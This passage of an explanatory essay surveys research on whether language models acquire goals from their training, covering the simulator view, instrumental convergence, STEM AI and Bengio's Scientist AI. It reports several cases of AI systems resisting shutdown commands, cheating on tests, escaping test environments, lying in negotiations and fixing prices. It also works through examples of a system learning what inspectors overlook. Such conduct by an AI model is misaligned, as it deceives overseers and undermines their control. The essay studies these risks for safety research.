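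Since all four accounts predict the same walks, training a model on the walks does not favour representing the correct account over the others. And if a model behaves exactly as though it wanted something, its behaviour alone can't show whether it does. Researchers can also look inside the model, but they still need to decide what would count as a goal.

### Does the model only play characters?

On one view, all the goals in a language model's output belong to characters that it simulates. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to several earlier writers, including Andreas, Murray Shanahan and the pseudonymous janus, who wrote the essay *Simulators*. Andreas concludes that the encyclopedia network as a whole is clearly not an agent, because its articles contradict each other, even though it can imitate a particular author on demand. The strictest version, which Marks and colleagues call the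 operating system view, extends this to trained assistants. On this version, the model is like a neutral simulation engine, and the assistant is like a person inside the simulation. The assistant's goals are not the engine's goals, just as people's goals are not goals of the laws of physics.

Some of the best recent evidence for this view comes from using a trained assistant outside a conversation. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation format, it treated them as part of a data file and continued the file with details such as the Python version, instead of writing a poem. A system with a settled wish to help people would presumably have tried to write about cats. Karvonen's chess model also fits this view, because after a messy opening it imitated weak players when it could have played to win.

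Saying that a model "only simulates" a character's goals can mislead, because simulated goals can have real effects. If the model writes a character's plans and nothing carries them out, the goals have no more effect than a simulated storm, which makes nobody wet. But if the text controls software, the goals can determine what the software does, just as a simulated multiplication gives the right product. Marks and colleagues mention a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximize the profit of a simulated business, and it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Whether the goal belonged to the model or to a character, the system selected actions for the profit they would bring.

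### Do human drives come with the imitation?

People fear death, want status and get frustrated, and their writing reflects this. A model that imitates them well might acquire similar drives. This worry also motivates Yoshua Bengio's proposal for AI that doesn't imitate people.

Some behaviour of trained assistants is hard to explain without imitation. According to Marks and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seems to get worse when it does. Training for success at the game would hardly reward that, so the panic probably comes from text in which people panic. But a Claude model that ran a vending machine business promised a customer a delivery in person and described its outfit as a navy blazer and a red tie. Since the model could describe a blazer without having one, it could presumably describe fear without having any.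 The panic is better evidence than the blazer because Gemini's reasoning also seemed to get worse.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models absorb human values but not human drives. Living things must keep repairing and feeding themselves or they die, and natural selection has given them internal signals that steer them away from danger. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry because ancestors that swallowed poison left fewer descendants. A language model doesn't have to keep itself alive, and its goals come from users' prompts. Heylighen concludes that models have no motive to preserve themselves or dominate anyone, but thinks they need the values they absorb from text, which the paper defines as systematic preferences, to tell what is relevant.

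This is a good reason to doubt that a model's plea not to be switched off reflects a need like hunger, but a weaker reason to expect that a model will never act to avoid being switched off. Evolution explains how animals came to protect themselves, but a model could learn the same behaviour from accounts of people and animals doing it. A prompt can also supply a goal that is easier to reach if the system keeps running. So a model could be disposed to preserve itself without having anything like the biological drive, and that disposition may matter more for safety than the drive does.

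### Could a predictor contain a goal-seeker?

Training might also produce a goal that belongs to no character. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that training is a search for a model that scores well, and that the model it finds might itself search for outcomes that are good by its own standard. They called such a model a mesa-optimizer.

Training a model to predict text could encourage it to search for ways to reach a goal. For example, a grandmaster's moves are easier to predict by looking ahead for checkmate. But checkmate is the grandmaster's goal, and the model should drop it when the next document is a recipe. A goal-seeker in the worrying sense would keep its own goal from one document to the next. Ordinary pretraining does little to encourage such a goal, because the next passage comes from the corpus whatever the model predicts, so the model can't use its predictions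 to bring anything about. Still, a model that predicted well for the sake of some further goal would get the same score as one that simply predicted well, so training on the score alone couldn't distinguish between them.

In reinforcement learning, a system's outputs affect its training. Marks and colleagues point out that networks with random initial weights have learned to play chess and Go better than any human without seeing a human game. So a system can learn to play to win without any corpus, as long as somebody rewards winning.

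Marks and colleagues also describe how a language model could pursue something that none of its characters wants. If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored, even though no character cares about engagement. Deception could work similarly. A model that has to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics could play a character who lies, or switch to one whose knowledge really does stop in 2020, and its answers could be the same either way.

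The coin-flip test may be the best evidence so far of preferences outside the assistant character, because Claude was continuing the user's words when it wrote "heads". Marks and colleagues list several explanations. The model itself may have acquired the assistant's preferences, it may have learned to predict situations that turn out as the assistant would like, or the assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes. Whichever explanation is right, this preference seems to have come from training after the prediction stage, because the base model gave heads and tails roughly even odds.

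*The Value Axis* (2026) examines a direction in a model's internal activity that roughly tracks whether things are going well. Correct code, for example, scores higher on this axis than corrupted code. The researchers trained 50 models to pick one word over three or four random alternatives. The share of trials in which that word scored highest on the axis rose from 21%, which is close to chance, to 36.2%. Nothing in the training referred to the axis, so a learned preference can affect a more general internal measure of value. A system that pursues goals would need such a measure to compare outcomes. But another word still scored highest in almost two thirds of trials, and the experiment didn't show that the models looked for ways to bring the preferred word about. The effect again came from training on preferences rather than from learning to predict a corpus.

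### Pretraining or later training?

If models get their goals and values mainly from later training, the purposes in a pretraining corpus may matter less than they seem to. Several recent experiments suggest this, at least for the opinions and priorities models express.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' stances on topics such as immigration and abortion during fine-tuning on example answers. The stances often changed early. On immigration, a Llama 3 model's probability of giving a neutral answer rose by 0.38 when it was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and most of the rise came in the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, it hardly became more neutral, but its probability of giving a supportive answer rose by 0.15.

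The next stage, training on preferences between answers, usually changed the models' stances less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the standard datasets, in which the chosen and rejected answers express nearly the same stances. Obi and colleagues found much the same when they counted values in Anthropic's data. On climate change, however, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.20 with one method and 0.27 with another. When Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset whose chosen and rejected answers clearly differed in values, preference training could reshape the models' stances.

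*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports a similar pattern in Olmo 3, whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The researchers ranked 265 values by how the model answered 43,960 questions that each set two values against each other. The ranking changed most during fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and during preference training, and very little during reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning did little because it used only rewards that a program could check. Values related to safety rose during instruction fine-tuning and fell during preference training, probably against the developers' intentions. Part of the pattern may reflect how often the model refused requests, since refusing counted as evidence for many of the safety values.

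Later training can also give a model a stronger leaning than the data used in that training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned base models on answers to survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree. They varied the share of answers from each group in steps of 10%. On reworded versions of the training questions, the models leaned further towards the larger group than the data did. Letting a model reason before answering reduced this exaggeration. The models also leaned the same way, though less strongly, on questions that the training hadn't covered.

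Such leanings are not necessarily permanent. Further fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set of example answers removed whatever political leaning a model started with, but preference training on a balanced set left most of it in place. Models with similar final answers could also differ in how easily those answers could be changed. In one comparison, an intervention that changed the weights flipped 20% of the answers of models whose answers had favoured the Republican side throughout, but 36% of the answers of models that had started out neutral.

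Later training meant to instil one value can also instil or change others. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight models to express one of 15 values at a time, including privacy, humour and deception. Training for every value made the models' language more human-like, and the models also became more flattering and more inclined to validate the user.

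None of this rules out pretraining as a source. Bhatia and colleagues explicitly leave its contribution aside, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* provides some of the best evidence for it. The paper compares two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Love", while the Llama-based model favored "Freedom". Before any later training, the Gemma and Llama models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave to words about relationships and achievement.

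The researchers then trained their own reward models on identical data. The gap between the models built on Gemma and those built on Llama was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stopped shrinking. It took about 100,000 pairs of answers to largely offset this gap. For reward models built on a third family, Qwen, 100,000 pairs weren't enough.

These experiments don't show that the corpora caused the difference, let alone which documents did, since Llama and Gemma also differ in other ways. A high score for "Freedom" also doesn't show that a model pursues freedom.

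The two sets of results can be reconciled. Later training seems to have most influence on the topics its examples cover, such as immigration, while leanings from pretraining may persist on topics the examples barely cover. Liu and colleagues found that opinions shifted less on questions outside the training data, which fits this explanation, but nobody has tested the explanation directly on the reward models.

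Ordinary fine-tuning, which comes later, is also learning from a corpus. The model learns to predict example answers token by token, much as it earlier learned to predict documents. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on WildChat made models neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to give neutral replies or refuse. Those models learned their stance by imitating a set of text that was smaller and more uniform than the original training corpus.

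What a model learns from a fine-tuning set also depends on what it has already learned. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports that training Olmo on buggy code lowered some of its safety-related values. The researchers could not predict this change by using a separate text-similarity model to analyze the meaning of the code, because the code looked like harmless programming. They predicted it with moderate success from Olmo's internal activity as it processed the same code.

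## Can a system without motives be built from restricted data?

Since later training builds on what a model already knows, a developer who wants to keep out unwelcome motives might restrict the data from the start. Two proposals take this approach. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, described an AI that doesn't model minds in detail. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 work on mesa-optimizers, described one that learns only from science, engineering and mathematics. Both systems would still have goals, since they would work on tasks that people set, but they would lack detailed knowledge of people. That might prevent some dangers, but a system can acquire goals from the rewards it gets in training, even if no document mentions those goals.

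### Two plans for an AI that knows little about people

Yudkowsky proposes a "behaviorist genie", where a genie is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines it as an AI whose design keeps it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. This limit would make it hard for the AI to manipulate its programmers and somewhat harder for it to improve itself. The AI would also be less likely to simulate a person so accurately that the simulation could suffer. It could still be extremely good with material objects and technology.

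The designers could have the system detect when a problem is about to require modelling a mind, and switch to an approved model. Or they could use an algorithm that they fully understand and that can't improve itself, and limit what it learns. For the first design, they need a reliable way to tell when the system is modelling a human, including when it models something humans have affected, as they have most things an engineer works with. A system that predicts traffic is modelling drivers, and one that predicts the last line of a sorting function is modelling a programmer to some degree. People could approve each new subject by hand, but Arbital notes that this would be very demanding if the system started on a new one every second.

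A simpler proposal is "STEM AI", which Hubinger (2020) describes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which examine what goes on inside a model, to make sure that it isn't modelling anything else. The main hope is that a model without a detailed picture of human behaviour would be much less able to trick people. Hubinger adds that modelling an agent such as a human makes a model more likely to become an agent itself.

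### What ignorance of people might prevent

Hubinger refers readers to *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) for the case against letting an AI model humans. Its main argument is that we can check a system's work more reliably if the system doesn't know what we like. Its example is an AI that designs a city's transport system. If the AI has learned what people approve of, its designs may look better than they are.

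A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Two systems each produce 100 designs, 50 good and 50 bad, and the inspectors approve every good design. The first system knows nothing about the inspectors, who catch 90% of its bad designs and approve the other 5. Of the 55 designs they approve, 91% are good. The second system has learned what inspectors overlook, so they approve 40 of its bad designs, and only 56% of the approved designs are good. Although the inspectors are equally careful in both cases, their approval is much weaker evidence that a design from the second system is good.

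Kumar and Garrabrant admit that ignorance wouldn't remove this problem completely. If engineers keep adjusting a system until they find no more flaws, they may be left with flaws they can't see. But they expect this pressure toward hidden flaws to be weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its judges.

A system's ignorance of what people value might also limit the damage from programming errors. A programmer could accidentally reverse the sign of an objective, so that the system minimises what it should maximise. This would produce bad solutions if the objective concerned puzzles, but a system whose objective was a detailed model of what people value might work against the things they value.

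The idea that a model becomes an agent by modelling agents has less support. Hubinger makes the claim in a parenthesis and gives no evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant also think systems that model humans are more likely to develop agent-like parts, but they expect the difference to be small. Karvonen's chess model seems to have imitated players without trying to win.

The claim is more plausible for models that learn to imitate people. A model that can write a manager's plans needs only an instruction and some software to start carrying them out, as Claude did when it ran a simulated business. A model trained only on theorems would have no such plans to copy, so it would have to learn to pursue goals some other way.

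### What could get past the restrictions

Hubinger points out that a model confined to its subjects could still build models that aren't confined to them. Suppose engineers ask it for a better way to allocate electricity, and it designs a program that learns from consumption records. That program will learn when people get up, cook and go to bed, even though the original model never considered any of this.

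Hubinger sees two possible remedies. Developers could try to prevent the model from searching for the best way to achieve something, or make sure any such search is "myopic". A myopic system chooses its output by a fixed standard and ignores the consequences. For example, a myopic theorem prover would write whichever step looked most like a correct one, regardless of what a reader might do with the proof.

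Preventing the search altogether would be difficult in engineering. Discussing a related proposal, Hubinger doubts that we can separate modelling from optimization, because a model that can identify the best action probably has to run some kind of search. If we ask for the lightest bridge that can carry ten tonnes, the system has to compare bridges. Developers could block such questions, but then the system would be of little use to engineers.

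Information about people also leaks in through the documents themselves. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even abstract puzzles contain a little information about the people who designed them. Ordinary scientific papers, which state their aims, contain much more. A developer could have a language model rewrite the papers without the aims, but the new text might then carry hidden traits of that model, as the numbers from the owl-loving teacher model did.

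### Why almost any goal might lead to the same subgoals

Hubinger expects that even if all of this worked and the model knew nothing but mathematics, the best possible solver of such problems would probably have goals that conflict with ours. The reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. For example, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that a program built to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers.

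*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists several intermediate goals of this kind: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. That goal has nothing to do with people, but the AI would have reason to acquire more computers, which would produce more decimals, and to stop people from switching them off. Even a goal as modest as making exactly 32 paperclips might lead an AI to go on acquiring resources to keep rechecking the count, if it had nothing better to do with them.

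*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) makes the same point about chess. A system that aims to play good chess can't play while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

A small calculation shows why the subject matter seems to make no difference. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. If people switch the system off, one of them follows, and if it stays on, it can bring about any of the other nine. We know nothing about its goal, so we treat each outcome as equally likely to be the one it ranks highest. Staying on is then the better choice for nine out of ten possible goals, whether they concern chess, pi or politics.

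Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, develops a much more general version of this reasoning and concludes that it contains "an element of truth". But it often yields few predictions. Suppose one option would let an agent choose between outcomes A and B, and another would let it choose between C and D. Neither option gives the agent more power in any sense that would help us predict its choice, so we need to know what it wants. An option that kept all four outcomes available would be at least as good as either, whatever the agent wanted. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power, and a theorem prover on a university server is not such an agent.

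The argument also assumes that the system chooses between outcomes in the world. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project in Utrecht, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves that its designers defined. More computing power will help the program search that space, but the search can't include stealing a computer, because that isn't a chess move. This seems right for a traditional chess program. It would also apply to a prover that can only output the next step in Lean and whose search never looks beyond the proof.

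The post concedes that a system with a wider range of actions might find the strategies that worry Omohundro, but says that assuming such a range begs the question. Developers now routinely provide one, because agents that can edit files and run programs are more useful. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which is sceptical of much research on AI scheming, describes two such cases. In one report, agents playing against the chess engine Stockfish occasionally changed the board in their own favour, especially when told that they couldn't win by normal play. In another, models working through mathematics problems were instructed to shut themselves down, and they sometimes overwrote the shutdown command even after being explicitly told not to.

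The models cheated or resisted during chess and mathematics tasks, which are about as neutral as tasks get, so a neutral task doesn't guarantee harmless behaviour. But these were general models trained on human writing, and they could have picked up the idea of cheating or resisting from it. The reports don't show what a model trained only on mathematics would do.

### Goals that come from rewards

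Restricting the corpus does not protect against motives that come from reinforcement learning. Developers are likely to use this method for mathematics and code because a program can check the answers. It strengthens whatever the system did before it received a reward, including behavior that helped only by chance.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives several examples. In one, researchers rewarded an agent in a simple game for opening chests with keys. When keys are scarce, picking up every key is a good way to open more chests, so the reward strengthens both key collecting and chest opening. In an environment with plenty of keys, the agent collected keys and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, and in new environments it cut them down so fast that it destroyed the forest. Neither agent needed to read that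 keys or timber were valuable to learn these habits.

The reward can also be wrong. Researchers wanted a robot to put a red brick on top of a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of the red brick's top when the robot let go. The robot learned to stand the red brick on its end and then let it fall.

The same thing could happen with a corpus of nothing but theorems. For example, a prover might earn one point for each proof that Lean accepts and be able to request extra computers. If it proves 40% of the theorems with one computer and 60% with ten, requesting nine more gains it 0.2 points per theorem on average, so training will strengthen that habit, although no theorem mentions computers. The prover might then keep requesting them for easy theorems that don't need them, much as the agent in the game kept collecting keys. If the reward subtracted 0.03 points for each extra computer,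 the prover would lose 0.27 points by requesting nine, more than the 0.2 it gains, and training would discourage the habit. The corpus is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the reward.

A habit of requesting computers is a long way from a plan to take over the world. Thorstad argues that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together claims of very different strength:

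- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would probably pursue power.
- They would probably pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money helps with most human goals, and most people want some, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and about fairness. An argument for catastrophe has to show that an AI system would pursue resources even when doing so seriously harms people. Thorstad examines an informal argument for this claim and a leading mathematical one, and finds that neither establishes it. That seems fair, though it doesn't show that the claim is false.

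Part of Thorstad's reasoning counts against restricting the data. Thorstad expects language models to avoid the mistakes of the agents with the keys and the trees because the models have learned from text on nearly every area of human knowledge. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly. It refused and gave moral reasons, which models learn from writing about people. A STEM AI rewarded for finding cures would have been trained on text about tumours but not on text about why it is wrong to cause them. It would be less able to trick people into taking part in an experiment, but it would also have a weaker grasp of why it shouldn't try.

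But knowing the right answer doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In August 2026, researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, investigated an incident in which OpenAI had given agents tasks that were accidentally impossible to solve honestly. More than 1,200 agents set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate their cheating, and hundreds broke out of their test environment. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said that the agents also worked hard to get better internet access because it might be useful in general.

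This is good evidence for Thorstad's second claim and much weaker evidence for the third, since cheating on a test is much less serious than disempowering humanity. It also doesn't show whether the agents' behaviour came from rewards or from human text. If it came mainly from rewards, a purely scientific corpus would not have prevented the behaviour.

### An experiment that removed text about AI

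*Alignment Pretraining* tested a much milder restriction than the ones Yudkowsky and Hubinger had in mind. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, and varied only the training text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a blocklist to flag documents that discussed AI or described intelligent non-human characters, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000, in a negative way. They replaced the flagged documents, which made up 9.3% of the main pretraining data, with repeats of others.

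Two more models were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. In one set, AI systems behaved badly in high-stakes situations, while in the other they behaved well and the documents explained why the systems had rejected the alternative.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own values. The bad option always offers something that would help with many goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote some of the questions from articles and similar sources, and the rest from textbooks. The artificial documents covered only the situations in the first group of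 questions.

| Text about AI in the corpus | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary amount, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary amount, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering the data to reduce discussion of AI clearly changed the answers, but adding good examples changed them far more, even on questions the examples didn't cover. Doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. For getting good answers, then, adding more of the right values to the corpus worked better than reducing discussion of AI.

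A model with no preferences would pick between the two options at random and make the bad choice 50% of the time. The model trained on ordinary text was close to that, at 45%, while the filtered model noticeably favoured the good option. By this measure, removing text about AI made the model less neutral. The filtered model may have drawn on what it had read about helpful people or reliable software, though the experiment doesn't test this.

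The questions also don't measure motives. The researchers say they show how a model predicts that an "AI assistant" will behave. A model could predict that assistants avoid shutdown without being inclined to avoid it, just as it could predict that burglars avoid the police. The prediction still matters, because a developer who turns the model into an assistant will have it play the role it was predicting. But the models only chose between written options, because they were too limited for realistic tests with tools and long tasks.

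The differences partly survived later training. The researchers gave all the models the same conversation fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made the bad choice 9% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

The model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI also ended up making fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that bad examples simply produce bad behaviour. The researchers suggest that behaviour may be easier to correct in later training if the model has already seen many examples of it. If so, a model that had never seen text about deception or power could be harder to train not to deceive people or seek power. But the researchers trained each version only once, so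 some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

We can't tell from the experiment whether STEM AI would work, because the filter removed discussions of AI, while a corpus of science and mathematics would also leave out most writing about people. Leaving out that writing could have a larger, smaller or opposite effect.

### What a restricted system could and couldn't do

Removing text about AI lowered the average score on seven standard tests, measured after later training, only from 49% to 48%. Removing nearly everything about people would presumably reduce ability much more, since the system would have trouble understanding what its users wanted.

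Kumar and Garrabrant regard this as a serious difficulty. To use a system that doesn't model humans, somebody has to turn each task into a specification that doesn't depend on understanding people. For a transport system, engineers might specify a budget, a maximum journey time and a number of passengers per hour. If they forgot to say that people in wheelchairs must be able to board, nothing in the specification would lead the system to provide ramps. A model with more information about people might detect the omission.

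STEM AI also couldn't help align later AI systems with human values, because its own safety depends on not thinking about humans. Hubinger considers this a major weakness. The system's inventions might make powerful AI easier to build without making it safer. Developers could direct it towards technologies that might help with alignment, such as emulating a human brain on a computer, but Hubinger is unsure whether this would work. Hubinger still thinks a system confined to science could be enormously valuable, for example by helping cure major illnesses.

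A commenter on the Arbital page is more dismissive of the behaviorist genie, and would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. The commenter also doubts that they would gain much safety, because control methods that failed as soon as an AI started thinking about people would already be deeply flawed. This second point is hasty, because the inspectors in the transport example can do their job well until the system learns what they overlook.

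The prediction about what people would give up has held up well so far. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians used several proof checkers to confirm that every step was valid. Claude is not a specialised system, and Yates (2026) identifies it in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* as a large language model.

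This doesn't show that training on novels makes a model better at mathematics. To find out, we would need to train a model only on mathematics, with similar effort and computing power. But a developer who restricted the training data today would give up an approach that has already produced some of the strongest results in mathematics.

People have trained useful models on very restricted data, such as the physics model Walrus, the astronomy model AION-1, and the networks that learned chess and Go without human games. They could define each task as a prediction or a game with fixed rules, so the system didn't need to understand what anybody wanted. None of these systems could take on a research project described in English, and that ability is much of why Claude is useful to a mathematician.

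Mathematicians may not need a restricted system to get the reliable checks that Kumar and Garrabrant want. When Lean checks a proof, information about what people find convincing doesn't help a model pass. People still have to make sure that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant, and Lean doesn't monitor what a system does while searching for a proof. No such checker exists for a transport system, so people make the final judgment, and a general model may have learned their blind spots.

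## Can text be marked so that a model learns from it without imitating it?

Developers could keep what people write about their opinions, products and plans, and record each piece as something that somebody said. A model could then learn that a company calls its drug safe without learning to call the drug safe itself. This is one of two main ideas behind Scientist AI, a design from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025. The other is never to reward the model for the effects of its answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the design and prove a theorem about its safety in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, but much of their case rests on assumptions that they argue for but don't prove.

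### From sentences to records

To keep a model from imitating human drives, Bengio and colleagues start with a process they call contextualization, which turns everything in the corpus into statements that are either true or false. It labels each statement as a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations are direct measurements, the outputs of computations that somebody ran, and proven statements. A communication act records that somebody said or wrote something, along with the source, venue and time. The process should label doubtful cases as communication acts.

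Three sentences show the difference. The temperature example comes from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, and the drug example is adapted from one about a company's product in Lu and Bengio's *AI Safety* (2026).

| Original sentence | Record | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "The average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 was 55.9°F" | The same sentence, as an observed fact | Nothing |
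| "Red is the best color" | "Yoshua Bengio said 'Red is the best color'" | Whether he meant it |
| "This drug is safe" | "Company X stated in March 2026 that this drug is safe" | Whether the drug is safe |

None of these records is itself a claim that something is good or bad, so relabelling could turn an opinionated corpus into one with no value judgments of its own. But the opinions would still be there in quotation marks, and anyone could recover them.

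Bengio and colleagues state what contextualization has to achieve, but they don't supply a finished algorithm. Real documents would make contextualization difficult. A drug company's leaflet might read, "Three of our 2,000 patients had liver damage, so this drug is safe." The number is a measurement, but the reader knows it only from the company's report. A cautious process would record the whole sentence as the company's statement, and would have to treat most scientific papers the same way.

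The labels would also achieve little by themselves. An ordinary language model trained on the relabelled sentences would learn to write like Company X after the words "Company X stated". Scientist AI therefore also changes what the model learns to do.

### The hidden variable "this drug is safe"

The Predictor, the central part of Scientist AI, receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true, rather than continuing text. In LawZero's example, it gives a probability of 0.05 for rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Training pushes its answers towards the Bayesian posterior, which we get by starting with a probability for every possible explanation of the world (the prior) and updating those probabilities on all the records.

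A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that might account for a record. If the record is of someone making a claim, one of the proposals must be the claim itself. So when the Predictor learns from the company's statement, it has to estimate the probability that the drug is safe, even though no record gives this as a fact.

Suppose the Predictor starts with a probability of 0.5. It has learned that companies call a drug safe 95% of the time when it is and 80% of the time when it isn't. The company's statement then raises the probability only to

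(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54.

Next, an independent laboratory reports no serious harm. It would report this for 90% of safe drugs and 10% of unsafe ones, so the probability that the drug is safe rises to about 0.91. A language model trained on the company's leaflets would have learned to write "this drug is safe" whatever the laboratory found.

This method works only if facts usually explain what people say better than their habits of speech do. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an assumption that needs testing, but argue that a single fact about a drug can explain reports from many people in many languages, whereas an explanation based on habits would have to account for each speaker separately. That is plausible when patients and laboratories report independently on the same chemical, but less so when a hundred websites copy one leaflet, because the leaflet alone explains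 what they all say.

Bengio and colleagues give "Red is the best color" no hidden variable of its own, since they regard it as an expression of preference. "Torture is wrong" is harder to classify. Philosophers disagree about whether such sentences can be true or false, so one might object that any way of relabelling them takes a side. Bengio and colleagues reply that everyone can agree that somebody said "torture is wrong", whatever they think about morality. This is a good defence of recording that somebody said it, but the Explainer still has to classify the sentence itself. If it makes a claim, the Predictor has to give it a probability, which isn't required for a mere preference. Bengio and colleagues limit their accuracy argument to statements with a determinate truth value, and don't promise that the Predictor will find moral truth.

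Another difficulty is that "safe" is a thick term. Even if the Predictor knew that the drug damages the liver of exactly one patient in 1,000, people could still disagree about whether the drug is safe. The design treats ambiguity as a form of uncertainty, so an answer of 0.7 might reflect doubt about the drug, doubt about what "safe" means, or both. A user could instead ask whether the drug harms fewer than one patient in 10,000, but then the user has set the standard for safety.

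### Knowing how people write without writing like them

Relabelling leaves the information in the text intact. Bengio and colleagues argue that, in principle, someone could recover ordinary next-word predictions from the Predictor by asking it about possible continuations of a text. Software that did this repeatedly would be a text generator that could play any character in the corpus. The Predictor would therefore represent people's goals and could help to imitate those people, but it wouldn't imitate anyone by default.

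The experiments with "educational" insecure code suggest that a label may limit a behavior to certain situations without removing it. But those models learned to write the code, whereas the Predictor would learn only to judge statements about it, so the experiments are at best indirect evidence about Scientist AI.

### Training that ignores the effects of answers

Even a system that only makes predictions could have a reason to influence events. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the team's results. He can predict a defeat and then play badly to make it happen. Similarly, if developers rewarded the Predictor whenever its published forecasts came true, they might reinforce forecasts that cause panic. For example, a forecast that a drug will probably be withdrawn could lead to its withdrawal.

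Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it may not reward an answer for what happens after the answer's release. Training compares the Predictor's answers only with what a fixed set of records supports. Developers also can't pick the version of the Predictor whose published answers turned out best. They can, however, add later events to the records for a new training run, and the Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers if asked.

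Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. Roughly, training must treat two futures alike if they are equally probable and differ only in what happens after the Predictor answers. In one example, a point moves left or right along a line, and the published forecast affects the odds of each direction. If the Predictor itself is consequence-invariant, it must behave the same way when left and right are swapped. It therefore can't steer the point towards +5 from both sides, because the mirror image of that behaviour steers towards −5. But it could steer the point towards 0, which stays in place when the line is mirrored. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and they haven't worked out how much protection the condition gives in more realistic cases.

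When a forecast affects its own outcome, more than one forecast can be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which to publish. Suppose a forecast that a drug will run short makes people stockpile it. If the Predictor's published probability of a shortage is 0.9, people stockpile and the probability is 0.9, but if it is 0.1, people stay calm and the probability is 0.1. In Scientist AI, the scaffold, which is ordinary software around the Predictor, chooses between these accurate forecasts. It must follow explicit rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm.

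The scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it has the Predictor estimate how much the release would increase the risk of a harm that the designers have specified. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

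### What the safety theorem establishes

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its answers would raise the risk of the specified harm by more than an allowed amount despite the guardrail. They focus on harms that would require the Predictor to underestimate risks many times in a coordinated way. They group all possible Predictors by loss, meaning how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior.

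Under the theorem, the chance of training a dangerous Predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised networks at any one level of loss. The second is the largest factor by which training can increase that share at any level.

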